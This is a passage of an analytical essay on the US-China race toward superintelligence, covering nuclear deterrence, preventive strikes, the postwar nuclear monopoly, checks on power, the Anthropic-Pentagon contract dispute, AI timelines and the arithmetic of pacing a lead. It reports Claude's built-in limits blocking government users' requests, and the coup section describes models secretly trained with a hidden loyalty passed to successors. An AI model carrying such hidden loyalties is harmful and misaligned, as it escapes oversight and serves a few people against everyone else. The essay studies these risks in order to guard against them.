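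Aschenbrenner and Amodei would use the lead to negotiate a settlement. This takes less power, since the rival only has to believe that it will do worse by waiting. But nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word. The rival would therefore want to settle before the lead became decisive, and to keep its nuclear weapons as insurance. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would make such a settlement easier to trust.

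The leader could instead hand its authority to an international body, as the United States offered to do with atomic weapons in 1946. The body would need enough power to stop any country that built dangerous AI outside it. Pimpale gives the example of a treaty that creates a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and punishes defectors heavily. The countries running that project would together hold a decisive strategic advantage, so a losing state would want to know how many votes it would have before joining.

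AI Futures Project would rather share the technology and give up the lead. In its recommended Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up. Superintelligence is not built until 2040. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's new computing power. Neither side needs military superiority, but each needs a way to detect a secret project. The state that is behind has the least reason to attack because it gains the most, though it could catch up and then break the deal. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own creators give it only a 3–15% chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

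### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Supremacy and forcible prevention both depend on overpowering a nuclear-armed rival without suffering unbearable retaliation. Nuclear powers prevent this by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. They hide some of these weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move some around on land.

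*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming first strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. Moving submarines leave faint wakes that radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Satellites with lasers could spot even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The radar satellites could also track missile launchers on land. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived the strike. Missiles accurate to a few metres could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to order the strike.

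Pimpale argues that an AI leader could afford all this by the mid-2030s because AI would do the work of expensive engineers and administrators. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can overwhelm missile defences by building more missiles, but this no longer works if the interceptor costs only $100,000.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, which would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile; getting to $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Research, development and administration account for between 50% and 70% of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, so even if AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Some parts could get much cheaper,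 since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

James Fearon makes the case for deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

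Fearon also expects the rival to take countermeasures. It could confuse the attacker's sensors with decoys, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence could not predict because it would lack the necessary information. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior. Missile defence also wouldn't stop a nuclear bomb delivered by other means. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

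AI might instead disable the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon thinks cutting these systems off from outside networks and using codes printed on paper would make this much harder. Any disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Goldstein and Salib add that a threatened state could let more commanders order a launch, or build an automatic launch system like the Soviet "dead hand". Either would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

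Some people think all such arguments underrate superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no defence against them. Racing would make little sense in that case either, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power.

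Fearon's argument is most convincing when a rival has time to respond, and he accepts that politics and organisation affect how fast countermeasures arrive. A very sudden lead would be more dangerous, but the attacker would need time too. Putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would probably take years, and rivals could watch them go up. An AI lead of a few months would be little use against a nuclear deterrent unless factories could build the necessary hardware in that time.

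If deterrence survives, the leader's power has clear limits. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by whoever will accept the greater risk of nuclear war. A country defending its survival will usually accept a high risk. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to do better in wars over less vital interests. If China won the AI race, the United States could probably still defend its territory, but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

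### Attacking before it is too late

A state that is falling behind may not know whether its deterrent will survive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that what the state's leaders believe will matter more than the facts. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that RAND workshops had already concluded that AI could convince countries their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

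A lagging state that decides to attack cannot wait long because, as Pimpale notes, sabotage works only until the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. The best time to attack is therefore while the lead is still small, which is also when the attacker is most likely to be wrong about how the lead will develop. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

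The attacker could corrupt training data, hack a data centre, kill researchers or fire missiles. Threats of retaliation should deter a missile strike fairly well, because the victim would know who launched it. They deter covert sabotage less well, though Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide may achieve less.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because states may not attempt AI supremacy if they expect rivals to wreck the attempt. The essay calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. But a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before retaliating, whereas a saboteur has to guess when a rival's project has become too dangerous to leave alone. Acting too early could start a war over a project that was years from success.

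The country in front might also strike if it feared losing its lead. In a report for CNAS in August 2026, Jacob Stokes wrote that building AGI first would not automatically bring global hegemony, but he still wanted Washington to rehearse how and when it might stop China from building it first. According to the Taiwanese portal 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), Stokes later discussed options ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres, and admitted that these could lead to all-out war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's Global Times, answered that China should treat such strikes as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland. Hu is a commentator and doesn't speak for the government, but Beijing would very likely respond in some way.

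An attack is far from inevitable. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. Governments can also make attacks less attractive by spreading out their data centres, threatening retaliation or reassuring their rivals. These methods can conflict, because a country that makes its AI harder to destroy also makes its rival less confident of stopping a bid for domination. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience and better defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival builds. Spreading out data centres threatens nobody directly, so it is one of the safer preparations a government could begin now.

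### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States tried or considered several of these endgames. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the talks ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States offered international control, and Moscow rejected it. Meanwhile, Stalin had put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb using stolen American designs.

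Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear bomb, or at least before it could deliver one to the United States. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". According to Pimpale, the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

The United States probably could not have dominated the world even if it had been ruthless. It had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could still have overrun much of western Europe. By Pimpale's test, the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States lacked the will, and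 quite possibly the means, to stop the Soviet programme.

So the monopoly is good evidence that a technological lead doesn't always bring control, but weaker evidence about what a state would do if it could dominate. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A state that was nearly certain to win would find the choice much easier, especially if it could disable its rival without killing millions.

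AI could also widen its owner's lead because it already speeds up AI research, whereas owning atomic bombs didn't make American physicists any better at designing the next one. A leader with powerful AI might also detect a rival project in time to stop it. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test only afterwards, when its aircraft picked up radioactive dust. On the other hand, China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly.

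## Whether American dominance would be benign and could be justified

Most arguments for American dominance assume that the United States would use its power with restraint. Without that assumption, people in other countries would have little reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. The history of American alliances since 1945 offers some support for the assumption, but most of that evidence comes from conditions that superintelligence could remove.

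### The case for American self-restraint

In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. It can then dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order that they willingly accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, which it does by joining institutions that limit how it can use its power. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

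After the Second World War, the United States used institutions to limit its own power more thoroughly than any earlier winner of a major war. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It kept as much freedom of action as it could, but the institutions still constrained it somewhat. Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". A country that loses a trade dispute keeps its independence, just as a party that loses an election can run again.

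Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states. Foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their legislators, and new leaders have to work within existing laws. A US president, for example, needs an act of Congress to leave NATO. Ikenberry also argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, a coalition that wants its rivals to settle peacefully should start by accepting limits on its own power.

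Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book but is sceptical about its central idea of binding institutions. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good test of that idea. France and Germany opposed the war but had only a right to object, and the United States went ahead without the approval of the UN Security Council. Turkey's parliament had more effect because the United States needed Turkish territory to send a heavy division into Iraq from the north. When the parliament refused to let American troops invade from there, the Pentagon had to drop that plan.

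### The record abroad

The United States has treated many countries much worse than it has treated western Europe and Japan. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. Most of them supported authoritarian forces, and some helped overthrow elected governments, such as Guatemala's in 1954.

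A supporter of dominance could reply that the United States propped up dictators to contain the Soviet Union, and would have no reason to do so without a serious rival. But it had no serious rival when it invaded Iraq.

The current administration has also rejected much of the order that Ikenberry described. Posen's *Rise of Illiberal Hegemony* argued during Trump's first term that the president had kept pursuing American supremacy but dropped the liberal part. Ikenberry goes further in a February 2026 interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), saying that the second Trump administration is actively trying to dismantle the order and that America's allies now know a president like Trump can return. He thinks Congress would have to reduce the president's power to govern by executive order before other countries could trust American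 promises again.

Even a president who admired the postwar order might behave differently with superintelligence. In Ikenberry's theory, the leading state gives up some gains now in exchange for an order that will still favour it later. This makes sense if the state expects its advantage to fade, but it would have much less reason to make the trade if it expected to stay dominant permanently. The United States also needed its allies' soldiers, bases and markets after 1945. If AI supplied the soldiers and most of the economic growth, a refusal like Turkey's would matter far less.

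### Power without people

Checks on a government at home also depend on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection and let a small group take control of a country without persuading many people to help. Amodei fears that AI would remove the same protection in a dictatorship.

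They describe three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors, including ones the armed forces later use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or design weapons.

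Established democracies are vulnerable to all of these. Their laws make a coup harder to organise, but those laws depend mainly on officials who would resign, leak the plan or arrest the plotters. A dominance strategy could increase the danger because it favours large, secretive projects and quick military use of AI.

### The government and AI companies in 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested some of these checks. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Amodei three days in February to accept the new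 language. Amodei refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon's complaint was reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic and an army needs to know that its tools will work. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the two banned uses are among the most useful to a ruler who wants to do without human cooperation.

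Anthropic brought two cases over different legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (quoted in Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude, finding that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not the company's political views. The majority left it to the president and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

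On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about American dominance. Anthropic defied the military, sued it and won one of two cases, which is hard to imagine a company doing in China. But its refusal achieved little, because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The ban on mass surveillance that Anthropic had made a condition of the contract also covered only Americans, not foreigners.

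The administration has also sought more control over the companies' products. In July, CNBC reported that it was dictating which organisations could use the newest frontier models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). There is a good reason to restrict models that can find security holes in software, but a government that decides who gets the best models could also reserve them for itself, one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. In June, Trump said he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Fortune, 2026).

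Leaving the companies alone would not solve the problem. In his January essay, Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, the models and the expertise. He suggested that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by October the leading companies were setting up a national structure to govern themselves. That could help them watch one another, but it would offer little protection against a plan they all supported.

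### Which checks could survive superintelligence

Elections and courts would probably survive in some form, since many dictatorships have both. But elections and courts limit a government only if the people with weapons obey election results and court rulings. If AI controlled the weapons, those limits would hold only if the AI obeyed them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. A military AI trained this way could refuse to take part in a coup, as the commandos did in Moscow. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" doesn't rule out such a refusal, because a coup is illegal. But somebody has to tell the AI what the law is, and an AI that always accepted the president's interpretation would offer little protection against a president.

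A sturdier check is to make sure no single person or office has much better AI than everyone else. If Congress, the courts, the state governments and several companies all had systems as good as the president's, they would have a chance of discovering and stopping a plot, even if one of those systems had a hidden loyalty. But spreading the best models this widely would also make them easier for China to steal, so a government that cares mostly about its lead will be tempted to keep them in few hands.

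Other countries would need a commitment that binds the United States as a whole. A public promise can be legally binding by itself, as the International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 when it held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had ignored the court's interim order against such tests the year before, and it stopped testing in the atmosphere only when it was ready to test underground. To keep a promise to share power over superintelligence, the United States would have to give up far more than France did.

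Like a settlement with a rival, such a promise would have to take effect before the lead became decisive. Other countries could then enforce it if they controlled chips or data centres that the American project couldn't run without. Congress would have to write the promise into law so that the next president couldn't cancel it. Other countries would also need a way to check what the AI was trained to do, which may be the hardest part. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If the Pentagon can't be sure what an American company's model will do, a country such as Brazil has little chance of finding out.

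### Chinese dominance by the same tests

China's government faces fewer checks on its power than the US government. It holds no competitive national elections, and Ikenberry argues that its lack of independent courts and civil society limits its ability to lead other countries. China has a better recent record abroad than the United States, having fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But it was much weaker than the United States for most of that time, and its treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs is a bad sign of how it would treat others under its full control.

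*China won't win the AI race*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with keeping power that it may be quicker than Washington to stop an AI that threatens to escape control. The essay says Beijing is willing to put other goals ahead of speed, since it has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chip industry and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. The essay also gives the main objection, that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. Even if the Party kept AI under control, that would not prevent the permanent dictatorship that Amodei fears.

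*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay by a non-American writer, suggests that the CCP might tolerate more dissent if it didn't fear losing power, but notes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely loosened their control. The main risk it identifies is that a Chinese-led world would be prosperous but have too little freedom to discover and correct its moral mistakes. It attributes this risk to the system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan does much better. It concludes that an American lead is preferable.

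That is probably right, but the difference between the two countries would shrink if superintelligence removed the need for human cooperation. Americans can vote out a bad president every four years, so their system has a good chance of correcting itself over decades, but a permanent lead could depend on whoever held office in one year. People who are neither American nor Chinese, like the LessWrong member who asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, would have no vote in either country.

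### Arguments for a right to win

Even if American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, the United States might not be justified in taking large risks to get it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's interests from the claim that racing is morally right. If everyone's interests count equally, racing is morally right only if the country's victory would be much better for the world, not just for its own citizens.

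The argument from self-defence is that a country need not wait for a rival to gain the power to destroy it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing for it, and would become much more dangerous with time. Building AI is a milder step than a first strike, so it should need less justification. But self-defence allows only what is necessary to remove the threat. It supports building AI that could deter or defeat an attack, and supports dominance only if nothing less could keep the country safe.

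Supporters can also defend American dominance as the lesser evil. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a Chinese victory would lead to lasting tyranny and a 20% chance that an American one would. If racing raises America's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, it cuts the overall risk of tyranny from 50% to 38%. If tyranny and loss of control are equally bad, racing is justified as long as it adds less than 12 percentage points to the risk of losing control. But if an American victory had a 50% chance of ending in tyranny, the limit would fall to 6 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why the condition of American courts and elections affects how much added risk the United States could justify. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an agreement under which neither country becomes dominant.

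The third argument is that a government has a special duty to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and have to obey its laws. For example, it may give them vaccines before it sends any abroad. But this duty has limits when favouring them would harm foreigners rather than just help them less. Few people think a government may save its own towns from a flood by pumping the water into a neighbouring country.

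### Imposing risk on people who never agreed

If an American project has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the expected number of deaths is about 410 million, more than the population of the United States. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people at risk could not vote for the government that decided to run the project, and most Americans have never voted on that decision either.

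Consent can't be an absolute requirement. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking their permission, and restraint would also harm people without their consent. About 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that cured most diseases might save many of them. But even if superintelligence would prevent every death, and counting only people alive today, delaying it for a year would save lives on balance if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

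The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because most people benefit from roads and the same rules apply to everybody. A race for dominance might pass if the winner shared the benefits, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner propose. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could later refuse to share them, so whether the risk is fair depends on the same binding commitment that would make American power safe for other countries.

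Later generations have claims as well. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and permanent dominance by any country would leave them under institutions they couldn't change. Supporters of racing can answer that a lasting Chinese dictatorship would harm later generations in the same way. Concern for these generations is therefore an added reason to prefer options that keep decisions reversible.

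### When both sides use the same argument

China's leaders could make each of these arguments too. They have more than 1.4 billion citizens to protect, and they can point to an American plan for "global dominance" as evidence of a threat. If the duty to protect citizens permits the United States to race, it also permits China to, and both populations end up in more danger.

The argument from the lesser evil is less symmetrical because it depends on which country would rule better. Both governments can make the argument, but only one can be right, and each is judging its own case. Bauschard argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and a Chinese reader could fairly make the same complaint about many American descriptions of benevolent leadership. A rule that let any state race for dominance if it sincerely believed it would govern the world better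 would have permitted almost every great power in history to do so.

### A state that cannot prove its AI is safe

Suppose a state is six months from superintelligence, and its own engineers put the risk of losing control at 2%. Their evidence depends on secret methods that would help its rival if published. Outside experts, who can't see the evidence, put the risk at 20%.

The state might be right, and its leaders might say they can't endanger their citizens just because foreigners are unconvinced. But confident experts make mistakes. In March 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Competition makes such errors more likely to matter. If several groups can each take a dangerous step, the first to take it will often be the one that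 most underestimates the danger, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse.

If the rival would hold back, the state should wait, because self-defence gives it no reason to hurry. It can use the time to put its private evidence into a form that others can check. If the rival is about to build superintelligence anyway, and the risk of catastrophe really is 20%, the case for finishing first is strong. If the state's 2% estimate for its own project is also accurate, finishing first would protect foreigners as well as its own citizens. The state would still have no right to rule those foreigners afterwards, because stopping a reckless project doesn't require permanent supremacy.

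A rival can't see whether a state's safety estimate is accurate or what the state will do after it wins, so the rival might attack first. Even a state that believed its own estimate would therefore have good reason to let a few foreign experts examine the evidence under strict secrecy and to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent alone. It would give up some secrets and some power, but a state that wanted only to be safe could accept losing more of both than one that wanted to dominate.

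## How timelines, takeoff speed and the size of a lead affect the choice

A state that expects superintelligence in six months has less time to negotiate and to make the system safe than one that expects it in ten years. Some people conclude that a state with so little time has to race, and others conclude that it has to slow down.

### Why short timelines support both sides

The argument for racing is that diplomacy is slow. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear missiles began in November 1969 and took two and a half years to produce an agreement. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, similar talks that began next year would probably finish too late, so a government should make sure it builds superintelligence first. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article by Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger, made a similar argument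 from a short timeline. It predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields, and argued that the new administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage". Anthropic warned in *2028* that the chance to lock in a lead might not last long.

The argument for restraint is that safety research is slow too. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company hasn't solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

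Short timelines also affect what kind of restraint is practical. Jurkovic would press the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and would lobby California for a law or an executive order. He sees lobbying Washington as promising only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs in the next six months.

Diplomacy can be quick when the groundwork is in place. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a broader ban. A short timeline is therefore a better reason to start talks now than to give up on them. If Tegmark is right that a lead is worthless without control, the leader needs to make its AI safe before its rival catches up, so the size of the lead matters as much as when advanced AI arrives.

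### How fast AI is speeding up

The best public evidence on timelines is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

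Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their own work might have to go four to nine times as fast. They need still more help as they use up the easy ideas. Cotra's rough guess is that they now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

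METR's estimate is quite uncertain. It comes mainly from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Some of the acceleration may have had other causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

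Even so, the assessment changed forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

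### Takeoff speed and the value of a lead

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring it by the pace of progress in physical technology, such as batteries and spacecraft, once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. The measure is how many years of ordinary progress the world then makes in one calendar year. In a fast takeoff, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman in a matter of months, then invents technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate chip factories and the rest of its supply chain, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all.

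A six-month lead is worth more in a faster takeoff because the leader gets more done in that time. The leader's weapons would be six months ahead at the usual rate of technological progress, but five years ahead if AI produces a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely. For a six-month lead to match the 20 to 30 years that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991, weapons technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, and factories would have to keep up. So a small lead is decisive only if takeoff is very fast in the physical world as well as in software.

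One reason to expect a slower takeoff is that some parts of AI research are hard to check. A researcher can quickly measure whether a new method raises a test score, but finding out whether the higher score makes the model more useful takes much longer. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to include this difference. The adapted model assumes that AI's judgement about real usefulness improves only a sixth as fast as its judgement about which small experiments will work at full scale. Under that assumption, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029, rather than in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve equally fast.

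The size of the difference is a guess, but the idea fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that agents could not yet do open-ended research well. Even this sceptical forecast leaves only 26 months, slightly less than the missile talks took. That would still give governments a real chance to negotiate, whereas the faster forecast would leave them about six months.

### How much time a lead can buy

A leader can slow down for safety until its rival catches up. Suppose both countries' AI has been improving at the same pace, and the leader is *L* months ahead when it slows to a fraction *r* of its rival's pace. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes *r* months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *r* months. The rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

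If a developer with a six-month lead slows to half speed, its lead lasts 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. In that time it makes progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so it gains six extra months for safety work. The table gives the results for other speeds.

| Leader's speed compared with its rival | Months until the rival catches up | Months of progress the leader makes | Months bought |
|---|---|---|---|
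| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 90% speed | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The time bought always equals the lead. The leader takes *L*/(1 − *r*) months to make *rL*/(1 − *r*) months of progress, and the difference is *L*, whatever *r* is.

The leader can still choose when to use its lead. If dangerous AI is a year of progress away, it could go at full speed for a year and then stop for six months, or go at two-thirds speed for 18 months. Its rival reaches the dangerous level after 18 months in either case. The first option lets researchers spend all six months studying the most advanced models, but the leader has to notice in time that it should stop. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning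 threshold in July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The leader can do better if AI has made it faster than its rival. Suppose the leader's pace has doubled and the rival's hasn't. The leader can drop back to its old pace and keep its six-month lead, giving up only the chance to widen it. Two years of ordinary progress would then take two years instead of one, so the leader gains a year. This is the best case for Amodei's claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether Chinese developers have sped up too.

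### If the rival copies or steals

The calculation assumes that the rival makes all its progress independently. In practice, Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models, and a rival that depends on copying will slow down somewhat when the leader does. If half of the rival's pace comes from copying, and that half falls in proportion to the leader's speed, the rival drops to three-quarters speed when the leader drops to half. The rival then needs 24 months to close a six-month gap, and the leader gains 12 months instead of six. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the rival could keep learning from models the leader had already released.

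Theft reduces how long a leader can slow down before a rival catches up. If spies steal training methods worth four months of progress just as the leader slows down, a six-month lead becomes a two-month lead. If the leader then works at half the rival's speed, the rival catches up after four months instead of 12. If spies steal the trained model, the lead disappears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model too. A slowdown also gives spies longer to steal a model while it is still the best in the world. A government therefore has to improve security first, whether it wants to use its lead to work on safety or to race.

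### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. The first was to work with outside evaluators, which Anthropic has since begun doing. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked, with help from governments where the law gets in the way. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as democracies can verify compliance.

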